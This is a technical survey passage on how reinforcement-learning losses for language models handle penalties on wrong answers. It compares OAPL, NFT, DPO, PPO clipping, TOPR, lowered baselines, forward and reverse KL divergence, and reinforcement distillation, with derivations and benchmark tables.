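A positive τ limits the responses with the highest advantages the most, because the term τR grows with the ratio. A negative τ has the opposite effect and makes the optimum very sensitive to small errors in A. The baseline determines the sign of τ, so a badly chosen baseline can make even this loss unstable.

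This matters for OAPL, the method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026), which fits λx to the advantage by least squares. That is the same objective up to a constant and a change of scale. OAPL is derived from the policy that maximises expected reward minus λ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy. For that policy, λx equals r − V, where V is λ times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/λ). OAPL estimates V from a group of sampled answers. On coding problems, training remained stable with answers up to 400 updates old. The resulting model matched or beat an open model trained with a version of GRPO, and its training used about a third as many generated answers.

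Sakhi and colleagues prove that estimating V from a small group makes τ zero or negative. They propose the advantage r − mean + λ, which guarantees that τ is at least 1. Adding λ lowers the baseline, which also stabilised training for Arnal and colleagues, and makes the weights of a group average λ instead of zero.

They compared the two baselines on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and answers 32 updates old. The lowered baseline trained stably with λ at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while with OAPL's baseline, entropy collapsed and accuracy was lower at small values of λ. The lowered baseline also worked better with answers up to 256 updates old. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OAPL because Ritter and colleagues in practice computed V with a larger λ than the one in the penalty, which brings V close to the group mean and makes the method more stable.

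### An implicit model of the wrong answers

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, obtain a bounded penalty by treating wrong answers as ordinary training data for a second, imaginary model. Suppose the behaviour policy μ solves a question with probability s. Its answers are then a mixture of correct ones, with distribution π⁺, and wrong ones, with distribution π⁻:

μ = s·π⁺ + (1 − s)·π⁻

The goal is to train the current policy π to match π⁺. Substituting π for π⁺ in this equation gives (μ − sπ)/(1 − s) as the distribution of wrong answers. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) maximises the likelihood of correct answers under π and of wrong answers under this implied distribution. This requires no second network, because the trainer can compute the implied distribution from π and the stored probabilities under μ.

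For a wrong answer with importance ratio R, the loss is

−log[(1 − sR)/(1 − s)]

This is the unlikelihood term with sR in place of p, plus a constant. As the answer's probability approaches zero, the loss approaches log(1 − s), which is −0.29 when the model solves a quarter of its attempts (s = 0.25). The factor is sR/(1 − sR). At R = 1 and the same s, it is 1/3, so a correct answer weighs three times as much as a wrong one, as it does with the group mean as baseline. At R = 0.01, the factor falls to 0.0025.

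Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight for each question, NFT and GRPO have the same gradient as long as the samples are on-policy, which explains the agreement with the group mean. Once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the samples, GRPO's clipping cuts off the gradient abruptly, whereas NFT reduces it gradually.

The loss still becomes infinite if a wrong answer becomes 1/s times as likely as before, because the fraction inside the logarithm reaches zero. NFT therefore caps the penalty on wrong answers that are gaining probability, and a looser cap lowered accuracy. In practice, it also applies the formula to each token separately, because probability ratios for whole answers vary too much.

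With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training on only the wrong answers or only the correct ones would lead to π⁺. Any benefit of combining them must therefore come from the limits of real samples and models. Chen and colleagues measured this benefit on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% | 52.8% |
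| GRPO | 49.5% | not run |
| DAPO, a refined version of GRPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

Training on wrong answers accounts for about a sixth of NFT's improvement on the smaller model and a little over a fifth on the larger one. Entropy fell when training used only correct answers and rose with NFT, which fits the earlier finding that penalties on fresh samples help a model keep exploring.

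### Direct preference optimization and its missing constraint

DPO, whose effect on probabilities came up earlier, also has a bounded loss. For a preferred response with ratio R₁ and a rejected response with ratio R₂, both relative to the reference model, the loss in the form that Zhang and colleagues give is

(1/β) · log(1 + (R₂/R₁)^β)

The DPO loss approaches its lower bound of zero as R₂/R₁ approaches zero. Negative preference optimization uses the same loss without the preferred response, multiplied by 2.

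The loss depends only on the quotient of the two ratios, so dividing the probability of both responses by the same number, even a billion, leaves it unchanged. Suppose the reference model gives each response a log-likelihood of −100, and β is 0.1.

| Model | Log-likelihood of the preferred response | Log-likelihood of the rejected response | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −100 | −100 | 6.9 |
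| First trained model | −90 | −110 | 1.3 |
| Second trained model | −110 | −130 | 1.3 |
| Third trained model | −200 | −240 | 0.2 |

The third model has the lowest loss, although the preferred response is about 10⁴³ times less likely than at the start. A bounded loss therefore does not guarantee bounded log-probabilities.

The DPO loss allows the preferred response to lose probability but does not by itself cause it. If every response had its own logit, a DPO step would raise the preferred response's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others alone, so the preferred response would always gain probability. In a real network, the penalty on the rejected response can outweigh that gain, as it did in Ren and Sutherland's runs. Nothing in the DPO loss counteracts this, but adding a likelihood term on the preferred response can.

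Naming a preferred response specifies where probability should move, but the model can also learn to give that response to prompts where it is inappropriate. When Zhang and colleagues used DPO for unlearning with "I don't know" as the preferred response, the model also began to give that answer to common-knowledge questions.

The table compares the penalties for a bad response with weight −1 and probability p. R is the ratio of p to the response's probability under the reference model or behaviour policy, x is log R, s is the solve rate, and R₁ is the same ratio for the preferred response in DPO.

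| Loss | Term for the bad response | Value as p approaches 0 | Push relative to the plain penalty | Course of log p under repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | log p | minus infinity | 1 | falls linearly |
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | 0 | p/(1 − p) | falls logarithmically |
| Negative preference optimization | (2/β)·log(1 + R^β) | 0 | 2R^β/(1 + R^β) | falls logarithmically |
| Quadratic penalty | x + (λ/2)·x² | plus infinity | 1 + λx | settles near x = −1/λ |
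| NFT | −log[(1 − sR)/(1 − s)] | log(1 − s) | sR/(1 − sR) | falls logarithmically |
| DPO | (1/β)·log(1 + (R/R₁)^β) | 0 if R₁ stays fixed | R^β/(R₁^β + R^β) | unconstrained, since only the gap to the preferred response counts |

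## Reducing the weight of bad samples the model has stopped producing

The bounded penalties replace log π(y) with another function. A trainer can instead keep the logarithm and multiply each bad sample's gradient by a factor that shrinks, or drops to zero, once the model has stopped producing that sample. Huo and colleagues' fading penalty, PPO and GRPO all work this way. Most such methods compute the factor from the importance ratio, R = π(y)/μ(y).

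### The importance ratio as a correction

A trainer who has samples from the behaviour policy μ, but wants the expected reward of the current policy π, can multiply each reward by R:

Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · r(y) = Σ π(y) · r(y) = J

The factors of μ cancel, leaving the true objective J, which is bounded. The gradient for each sample is R · r(y) · ∇log π(y), so if a wrong answer has become a thousand times less likely than it was under μ, the ratio r(y) cuts its weight to a thousandth. Each answer therefore counts in proportion to how often the current model would produce it.

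The noise in whole-response ratios grows quickly with length. Suppose the token ratios vary independently by about 10%. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the median of R over samples from μ is only 0.007, and a few responses with enormous ratios keep the mean at 1. By the usual measure of effective sample size, about 22,000 such samples are equivalent to one sample from the current model, compared with about three for responses of 100 tokens.

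Noise in the ratio is dangerous for bad samples because, as Le Roux and colleagues point out, a single excessive ratio can seriously damage the model. Most implementations give each token its own ratio rather than using one ratio for the whole sample. Yao and colleagues note that this biases the gradient, though the approximation is still sound while π stays close to μ.

### Clipping in proximal policy optimization

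PPO limits how much a trainer can gain by moving π away from μ. For a sample with advantage A, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) proposes to maximise

min(R·A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. GRPO applies the same formula to every token. With ε = 0.2 and A = −1, the objective equals −R as long as R is at least 0.8. Below that it stays at −0.8, so the gradient is zero and the trainer stops pushing the token down. Written as a loss, the term never falls below 0.8, which gives GRPO's loss its lower bound.

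Clipping removes the gradient that lowers a token's probability but does not add one that raises it, so updates on other tokens can keep lowering that probability. Clipping also limits each token separately. If all 100 tokens of a wrong answer fall to 0.8 of their former probability, the whole answer becomes about five billion times less likely.

The limit also stops useful learning. If a wrong token starts with probability 0.5, it gets no further penalty once its probability falls below 0.4, until the trainer collects new samples. Le Roux and colleagues argue that this restricts how far the policy can improve on μ and makes PPO brittle after more than a few updates on the same data.

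When a bad token has become more likely, the push against it is proportional to R and has no upper limit. With A = −1 and R above 1.2, the minimum selects the unclipped value −R, because PPO by design ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. A token whose probability has risen from 0.001 under μ to 0.5 gets 500 times the normal push.

*AsyncWebRL* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, describes this part of the objective as "unbounded below". Training maximises the objective, so the optimiser moves away from these unbounded values, whereas the log-likelihood penalty is unbounded in the direction the optimiser moves. But one rare token can still dominate an update.

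Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training agents to play Honor of Kings, an online battle game. Their system ran on 600,000 processor cores and gathered games from many policies, some of them far from the current one. Their remedy, dual-clip PPO, adds a floor when A is negative:

max(min(R·A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), c·A), with c > 1

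With c = 3 and A = −1, the objective cannot fall below −3, and the gradient is zero for ratios above 3. *UP* (2026) shows that a bad token then has a gradient only while its ratio is between 1 − ε and c. *AsyncWebRL* uses the same remedy with GRPO.

As a side effect, dual clipping can remove the penalty on bad tokens that the model now produces much more often. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.7, for example, has a ratio of 3.5, so it gets no penalty.

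Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest this could matter. They tried dropping every token with a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2, whatever the sign of its advantage. Models improved quickly at first but tended to collapse later. Training was steadier when they restored bad tokens with ratios above 3 and good tokens with ratios below 0.4. They restored both groups together, so the experiment does not show how much the bad tokens contributed.

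Yao and colleagues also removed the importance ratio from GRPO while keeping its clipping rule. On grade-school problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, performance hardly changed, whereas REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. The protection against collapse therefore came mainly from clipping, which zeroes the gradient on some tokens, and the ratio added little.

Removing the ratio also made it possible to widen the limits from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.4 and 3. With the wider limits, training was faster and stayed stable, except when all the data came from the initial model. A higher learning rate with the usual limits did not give the same improvement. Tian and colleagues saw training collapse with limits of 0 and 5, but they used older data and a different model. The two results suggest that trainers can relax the lower limit considerably but should not remove it.

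### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

PPO clips the objective, so the gradient vanishes outside the limits. Le Roux and colleagues instead limit the factor in the gradient itself. Their method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each question, record their probabilities and give each a reward, here +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
2. During training, compute each answer's ratio R from its current and recorded probabilities.
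3. For a correct answer, take a gradient step along ∇log π(y), whatever the ratio.
4. For a wrong answer, take a step along −min(R, 1) · ∇log π(y).

Correct answers get the ordinary fine-tuning update, so the model can still learn a correct answer that has become very unlikely. Wrong answers have full weight at first, and their weight shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce them. Capping the ratio at 1 prevents a wrong answer with a huge ratio from dominating an update.

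Le Roux and colleagues describe several other methods by the factors they apply to good and bad samples.

| Method | Factor for good samples | Factor for bad samples | Loss bounded below | Gradient noise | Learning of unlikely good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good samples | 1 | 0 | yes | low | fast |
| Plain REINFORCE on old samples | 1 | 1 | no | low | fast |
| Importance sampling | R | R | yes | high | slow |
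| Truncated importance sampling | min(R, 1) | min(R, 1) | yes | low | slow |
| TOPR | 1 | min(R, 1) | yes | low | fast |

The difference from PPO is clearest in the push on a single bad sample, here with ε = 0.2 and c = 3.

| Ratio R of the bad sample | Importance sampling | PPO | Dual-clip PPO | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
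| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

TOPR keeps a nonzero gradient on a bad sample whether the model's current probability for it is far below or far above the recorded probability, whereas dual-clip PPO has no gradient in either case. TOPR penalizes bad samples with the fading penalty of Huo and colleagues, with β = 1 and each response's recorded probability as the threshold.

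### The taper function and the need for a zero minimum

A factor in the gradient corresponds to some objective, and Le Roux and colleagues work out which one. Suppose the trainer confines R to the range from a to b before using it as the factor. The objective then contains μ(y) · r(y) · ρ(R, a, b), where ρ is the taper function:

- ρ = a · (1 + log(R/a)) if R is below a
- ρ = R if R lies between a and b
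- ρ = b · (1 + log(R/b)) if R is above b

Differentiating ρ with respect to log π(y) gives a, R and b in the three ranges, which is the confined ratio.

For good samples, TOPR sets a = b = 1, so ρ = 1 + log R, which is the ordinary log-likelihood plus a constant. For bad samples, it sets a = 0 and b = 1, so ρ equals R when R is at most 1 and 1 + log R above that. A wrong answer with reward −1 adds μ(y) · ρ to the loss. As its ratio R falls from 1 to 0, ρ also falls from 1 to 0, its minimum.

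Proposition 3.2 of their paper proves that the objective is bounded above if a = 0 for bad samples. If a is greater than zero and any reward is negative, the objective is unbounded for the same reason as with a plain negative weight. With a = 0.01, the term for a wrong answer becomes 0.01 · (1 + log(R/0.01)) once R is below 0.01, which falls without limit as R approaches zero.

The fall is slow, since ρ is still only −0.08 at a ratio of one in a million. But the push on the answer never drops below 1% of its full strength, however rarely the model gives that answer. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that any positive minimum must eventually make the model degenerate. The proposition proves only that the objective is unbounded, and Arnal and colleagues showed that probabilities can settle even when the loss keeps falling.

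The logarithm in the taper function is safe for good samples because 1 + log R never exceeds R, so TOPR's objective cannot exceed the expected reward when all rewards are positive. For a bad sample, the minus sign reverses the inequality, and this guarantee no longer holds.

### Comparison on grade-school problems

Le Roux and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with TOPR, PPO and DPO on the solutions that had made it collapse under plain REINFORCE. None of the methods received new samples during training. For DPO, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to 16 pairs per question, and for PPO they set ε to 0.2.

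TOPR reached the highest accuracy on the test questions. DPO also improved on the starting model but remained well below TOPR. PPO made little progress, because most solutions soon had ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

PPO was at a disadvantage here because it normally receives new samples after a few updates, and because Le Roux and colleagues define its ratio over whole responses. A 100-token response leaves the clipping range once each token is about 0.2% less likely. Implementations that clip each token separately can learn for longer.

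Of the four methods, only TOPR substantially reduced the number of invalid outputs, which lack a final answer in the required form.

Training went through the solutions only once, so repeated penalties on the same sample cannot explain the collapse under plain REINFORCE. Penalties on many similar solutions probably added up through the model's shared parameters. TOPR can limit this build-up, because a solution that updates on others have already made unlikely has a low ratio by the time training reaches it.

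Invalid outputs fell even more in a second task, in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned to judge whether solutions to competition problems were correct. After training with TOPR on 480,000 judgements, the share of its judgements that were invalid fell from 34.2% to 0.9%, and its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%. Le Roux and colleagues attribute this to the negative reward given to invalid outputs. However, they did not train a judge on good samples alone for comparison, and such a judge might also have learned the format.

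### What the truncation contributes

Two further experiments tested the two halves of TOPR separately. In the first, Le Roux and colleagues replaced the constant factor for good samples with min(R, 1), which gives truncated importance sampling. When bad samples greatly outnumbered good ones, training lowered the probability of most of the data, including correct solutions. TOPR recovered, but truncated importance sampling did not, because its weight on the correct solutions had shrunk along with their probability. With a larger share of good samples, the two methods performed almost identically, though truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher peak accuracy.

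The second experiment removed the cut-off at 1 and used plain importance sampling. In the standard setting it did as well as TOPR, but its gradients grew steadily larger as the model moved away from μ. Le Roux and colleagues suspected that the setting had hidden the problem, because only about a third of the samples were bad and they had capped the size of each update's gradient at 1.

They then raised the share of bad samples to 60% and the cap on the gradient to 100. TOPR did worse than before but still improved on the starting model. Plain importance sampling ended with 31% bad outputs, compared with 12% for the starting model. The importance sampling objective is bounded, so the damage must have come from the noise in the ratios. Because they changed the share of bad samples and the cap together, it is unclear which mattered more.

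The changes that make TOPR stable also bias its gradient, which differs from the gradient of the expected reward when a good sample's ratio is not 1 or a bad sample's ratio is above 1. TOPR also needs the recorded probability of every bad sample.

Long responses may be a bigger problem. If each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer becomes 1% less likely, R falls to 0.00004 and the answer has almost no effect on training. The method then amounts to imitating good samples. The solutions to the grade-school problems were at most 512 tokens long, much shorter than the answers of current reasoning models.

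### Later variants

*BAPO* adjusts the clipping limits before every update. According to *BAPO*, bad tokens usually dominate the loss because the model fails often early in training and writes longer answers to questions it finds hard. Fixed limits also exclude many unlikely good tokens. In a preliminary test, raising the upper limit improved accuracy and slowed the fall in entropy, while lowering the bottom limit did the opposite. The method therefore raises both limits in small steps until good tokens supply a chosen share of the loss. It outperformed GRPO at each age of data tested, whether GRPO used the usual limits or a raised upper limit. However, a higher bottom limit stops the model from learning from a bad token after a smaller fall in that token's probability. The trainer still has to choose the target share, the allowed range of each limit and the step sizes, although *BAPO* presents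 the method as a way to avoid manual tuning. Like PPO, the method depends on recorded probabilities.

RED-WEIGHT, from Yao and colleagues, needs no recorded probabilities. It multiplies each response's advantage by the exponential of that advantage. In the example of eight answers, each correct answer's weight rises from +0.75 to +1.59, and each wrong answer's weight shrinks from −0.25 to −0.19. The total weight rises from 0 to +2.0, so training is no longer on the boundary of collapse. Yao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding some imitation of all the responses, with more emphasis on the better ones. On mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, RED-WEIGHT achieved higher rewards than GRPO at a similar distance from the initial policy. But the exponential factor depends only on the reward, so it does not get smaller as a wrong answer becomes unlikely. The loss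 still has no lower bound, and the gradient is biased even when the samples are fresh.

*ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also avoids recorded probabilities, which a training system must keep matched to the right tokens and the right version of the model. It divides each response's loss by S, the response's average negative log-probability per token under the current model, and treats S as a constant when computing the gradient. A wrong answer whose tokens have an average log-probability of −10 is weighted a tenth as much as one with an average of −1. The resulting gradient is that of A · log S. For a wrong answer, A · log S still falls without limit as S grows, but more slowly, and S increases roughly as the square root of the number of steps instead of linearly. The division also magnifies updates on answers the model is very confident about, because their S is close to zero.

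Liu and colleagues tested ASymPO on three models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, using answers from slightly older copies of each model. Training with the plain weighted loss collapsed on all three. Training with ASymPO stayed stable, and its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was close to GRPO's.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 30.8% | 45.5% |
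| Negative weights multiplied by 0.2 | 36.4% | 29.6% | 45.5% |
| ASymPO | 37.0% | 31.7% | 45.1% |

Even the constant factor of 0.2, which never shrinks, prevented a collapse. The runs made three passes over 4,000 problems, or roughly 375 updates, so they do not show whether either method stays stable for longer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ASymPO does not limit how far the policy moves from the one that produced the data.

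In training its open model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek drops a response from the GRPO update if the response has a negative advantage and the average of log(μ/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold δ. Good responses always stay. DeepSeek argues that a model benefits most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead or destabilise training. The company reports that the rule made some otherwise unstable training runs more stable, but gives no measurements. Averaging over tokens can hide the problem Tian and colleagues found. A single token that has become 10,000 times less likely adds only 0.009 to the average of a 1,000-token response, so the response may stay in the update.

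The switch also depends on accurate recorded probabilities. DeepSeek takes them from the software that generates the answers, which can assign slightly different probabilities from the training software even when both run the same model. The average log-ratio therefore reflects this mismatch as well as the age of the data. The generating software may also exclude the least likely tokens when it samples, so DeepSeek records which tokens were excluded and excludes the same ones when computing π. Without this step, the two policies would cover different sets of tokens, and their ratio would no longer be a valid correction.

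## Adding imitation of good samples

The remedies so far all weaken the penalty on bad samples. A trainer can also leave the penalty alone and strengthen the pull of good samples by adding an imitation term to the loss:

L = −Σ w(y) · log π(y) − λ · Σ log π(y⁺)

The second sum runs over the responses y⁺ that the model should keep producing, and λ sets its strength. This sum requires no importance ratios or recorded probabilities, because it only raises the weights of some responses.

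### What the added term changes

With the imitation term added, the loss is still unbounded below for every value of λ, because any bad response that isn't imitated keeps its negative weight.

However, the imitation term can raise the total weight b, which affects where training ends. Suppose a correct answer A has a net weight of +1 and a wrong answer B has −3, so the total is −2. The model currently gives A and B with probability 0.1 each, and C, a wrong answer that was not sampled, with probability 0.8. By the theorem of Arnal and colleagues, training with a negative total favours answers that are already likely, and an idealised policy with a separate logit for each answer ends up always giving C. Imitating A with λ = 2.5 raises A's weight to +3.5 and the total to +0.5. The same policy then ends up always giving A, although the loss still has no lower bound.

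In this example λ = 0.5 would be enough, even though the total would still be −1.5, because A's logit would always rise faster than C's. A positive total is safer because it makes the end point independent of the starting probabilities.

### A lower baseline is a form of imitation

Lowering the baseline V by an amount δ has the same effect as adding an imitation term:

−Σ [r − (V − δ)] · log π = −Σ (r − V) · log π − δ · Σ log π

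The last sum covers every sampled response, good or bad. Arnal and colleagues lowered the baseline to put more emphasis on good samples. Yao and colleagues instead interpret this change as ordinary REINFORCE plus imitation of the older model that produced the responses.

In the example of eight answers, two are correct and the group mean is 0.25. The table shows the effect of lowering the baseline from this mean. The last column gives the combined probability of the two correct answers at the end of training, for an idealised policy that can give only these eight answers.

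| Baseline lowered by | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Total weight | Loss bounded below | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | no | 100% |
| 0.1 | +0.85 | −0.15 | +0.8 | no | 100% |
| 0.25 | +1 | 0 | +2 | yes | 100% |
| 0.5 | +1.25 | +0.25 | +4 | yes | 62.5% |
| 1 | +1.75 | +0.75 | +8 | yes | 44% |

A shift of δ = 0.1 makes the total weight positive but leaves the loss unbounded. At 0.25 the negative weights disappear, and the method is the same as discarding the wrong answers. Above 0.25, training imitates wrong answers too, and as δ grows the policy approaches the old one, which was right a quarter of the time.

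A lower baseline can also preserve a good answer that is rare in the data. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions, which have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data. If the baseline is the average reward of 0.58, the policy converges to the second action and loses the best one. Under the formula of Arnal and colleagues, the best action survives if the baseline is more than 0.18 below the average. If the baseline is 0.3 below, the best action ends with a probability of 0.1, so the next round of sampling can still produce it.

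Yao and colleagues also tested a shift of 0.1 on grade-school problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The shift still worked when answers reached the trainer after a delay, which the original experiments had not covered.

### A guarantee for answers missing from the data

Cao and colleagues proved that a lowered baseline can protect a model from overrating responses it has no data on. Their version changes the reward as well. It replaces r with a regularised reward

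r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the strength of the correction. The weight of a response is its regularised reward minus the group's average regularised reward, plus the shift δ.

Without the shift, this update is, up to a constant factor, gradient descent on the variance of the regularised reward among responses to the same prompt. The best policy under this objective gives every response the same regularised reward, so its variance is zero. Variance cannot be negative, so the loss has a lower bound even though many of its weights are negative. As with the quadratic penalty, training pushes a wrong answer's probability back up once it has fallen too far.

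The variance depends only on responses in the data, so a policy can look good on those while giving high probability to unscored ones. For the version without a shift, Cao and colleagues could prove that the result is close to optimal only by assuming that the data cover every policy the model might become. With the shift, the data need to cover only the policy used for comparison. If they cover some good policy well, the trained model performs nearly as well as that policy, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n prompts.

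Cao and colleagues prove that adding imitation of the behaviour policy is equivalent to training the policy in a game against an opponent. The opponent considers all the ways of scoring responses that fit the data and picks the one least favourable to the current policy, relative to the behaviour policy. Moving probability to unscored responses then doesn't help, because the opponent can assume they are bad.

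The result gives little guidance on how large a shift to use in practice. The proof uses δ = (m − 1)/(2m√n) for n prompts with m responses each, which is about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight responses each. Arnal and colleagues needed a shift of 0.1, but they used plain rewards, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that every policy's log-ratio to the reference model stays within fixed bounds. The second assumption excludes the case in which a response's probability goes to zero.

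### Forward and reverse divergence

People often add a "KL penalty" for moving away from another model without specifying the order of the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence depends on that order, and only one order protects against an unbounded loss.

The forward divergence, KL(μ‖π), averages over responses from the behaviour policy μ. It equals −Σ μ(y) · log π(y) plus a constant, so adding it with coefficient λ is equivalent to lowering the baseline by λ. This restores the loss's lower bound once λ is at least the magnitude of the most negative weight, which is 0.25 in the example of eight answers.

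The reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the current policy's own responses:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The logarithm still goes to minus infinity as a response's probability π(y) goes to zero, but π(y) shrinks fast enough that their product goes to zero. Suppose the behaviour policy and the reference model both assign probability 0.2 to a wrong answer with weight −1. Suppose also that the other answers keep their relative proportions as this one becomes less likely.

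| Probability of the wrong answer | Change in its term of the loss | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.46 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| one in a million | −2.44 | 2.26 | 0.22 |
| one in a trillion | −5.20 | 5.03 | 0.22 |

The forward divergence grows almost as fast as the wrong answer's term falls, and with λ = 1 their sum never drops below −0.18. But the reverse divergence levels off at log(1/0.8), or 0.22, so no fixed coefficient lets it offset a term that falls without limit. When the wrong answer's probability is one in a million, the penalty lowers its logit with a strength of 0.2, while a reverse divergence with coefficient 1 raises it with a strength of about 0.00001.

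The reverse divergence is still useful because it becomes large when the model moves probability to responses that are very unlikely under the reference model, such as garbled text, so it influences where the removed probability goes. It also works well with the expected reward, which is already bounded. The regularised reward of Cao and colleagues comes from a reverse divergence too, but their loss averages the log-ratio over stored samples. Without the factor π(y), the log-ratio grows without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, which gives their loss its lower bound.

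### Direct preference optimization with a likelihood term

Likelihood terms became common in preference training in 2024, to counter the fall in the probability of preferred responses under DPO. In iterative reasoning preference optimization, a model answers reasoning questions, and the trainer pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. The loss is the DPO loss plus a likelihood term on the correct answer, and the improved model generates the answers for the next round. Meta used a similar term to train its Llama 3 models. DPO-Positive, also from 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model.

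The likelihood term works better here than with a plain negative weight, because the DPO loss cannot fall below zero. In the earlier DPO example, the reference model gave both responses a log-likelihood of −100, and the DPO loss started at 6.9. With a likelihood term of strength λ, the total starts at 6.9 + 100λ. As long as training does not raise this total, the log-likelihood of the preferred response cannot fall below

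−100 − 6.9/λ

The limit is −169 for λ = 0.1 and −107 for λ = 1. With many pairs, the limit applies to their average. There is no such limit with a plain negative weight. In the same example, the model with the lowest DPO loss gave the preferred response a log-likelihood of −200. With any λ above 0.01, that model is worse than the one that raised this log-likelihood to −90.

The imitation term was first used as a practical fix. Cao and colleagues extend an earlier proof that such a likelihood term also keeps a model from favouring responses that score highly only under its own implicit reward. But distillation experiments have since shown that a model can improve while the probability of a preferred response falls.

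### Reinforcement Distillation

Distillation trains a small model on answers from a stronger one, usually after discarding the wrong answers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, kept some of the wrong ones. Their method, Reinforcement Distillation, has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the small model on 78,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems.
2. Train it for one pass on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

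For a correct solution y⁺ and an incorrect solution y⁻, the loss in the second stage is

−log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| + α · log π(y⁻)/|y⁻|

where |y| is the length in tokens and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the second stage is ordinary fine-tuning, and at α = 1 the two solutions count equally. For values in between, the loss is α times the equal-weight loss plus 1 − α times imitation of the correct solution. With α = 0.8, a fifth of the correct solution's weight is added imitation.

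Xu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model after three passes of fine-tuning and compared several options for a second stage of training. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. The average covers five benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Second stage | Learning rate (in ten-millionths) | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
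| None | – | 76.7% | 41.9% |
| DPO | 2 | 81.3% | 47.2% |
| SimPO | 5 | 81.1% | 47.2% |
| α = 1 | 2 | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| α = 0.8 | 10 | 81.7% | 48.3% |

The lead of α = 0.8 over α = 1 is small. The averages have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points, and each row uses the best checkpoint of its run. The difference in stability was clearer. At the highest learning rate in the table, the model with α = 1 quickly reached about 81% on MATH-500 and then collapsed, while the model with α = 0.8 learned about as fast and stayed stable.

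Lower values of α lost much of the benefit of the wrong answers. At α = 0.2, accuracy stayed near its starting level, and at α = 0.5 it peaked at about 80%. Doubling the learning rate at α = 0.5 made the push from wrong answers stronger than at α = 0.8, but accuracy remained lower, so the balance between the two pushes mattered as well as their size. Xu and colleagues recommend fixing α at 0.8 and tuning the learning rate.

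Their final model was fine-tuned for five passes before the second stage, and the second stage raised its MATH-500 score from 80.4% to 83.1%. It used 131,000 training examples across both stages. DeepSeek's model of the same size, distilled from 800,000 examples, scored 83.2%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone had levelled off after about five passes, so more of it would probably not have produced this gain. The share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose on four of the five benchmarks and fell from 95.6% to 95.0% on MATH-500.

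Accuracy improved in the stable run with α = 0.8, even though the added imitation did not prevent displacement. Correct and incorrect solutions both steadily lost probability. Within correct solutions, tokens that were already likely tended to gain probability or lose little, while unlikely tokens lost more, as the squeezing effect predicts. Entropy fell quickly during the first 400 to 600 steps.

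Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that training converges to a point where the gradient is close to zero. The number of steps this takes depends on how far the starting loss is above the minimum loss. For any α above 0, the loss has no minimum, so the proof does not apply.

### Balanced weights in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills it in over several steps, often out of order. Computing the exact probability of a finished response is impractical, so trainers approximate its logarithm. Importance ratios magnify the errors of this approximation because they exponentiate the difference between two log-likelihoods. *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses weighted log-likelihoods without ratios.

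They start from the policy that maximises the expected advantage minus a reverse divergence from the old policy. Fitting the current policy to this target gives a weighted log-likelihood loss whose weights are proportional to the exponential of the advantage A. These weights are all positive, so a group of equally bad answers would still receive imitation. To prevent this, wd1 subtracts a second set of weights:

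w(y) = e^A(y) / Σ e^A − e^−A(y) / Σ e^−A

The sums run over the group, so each fraction adds up to 1 across the group's answers and the total weight is zero. If all answers have the same reward, every weight is zero.

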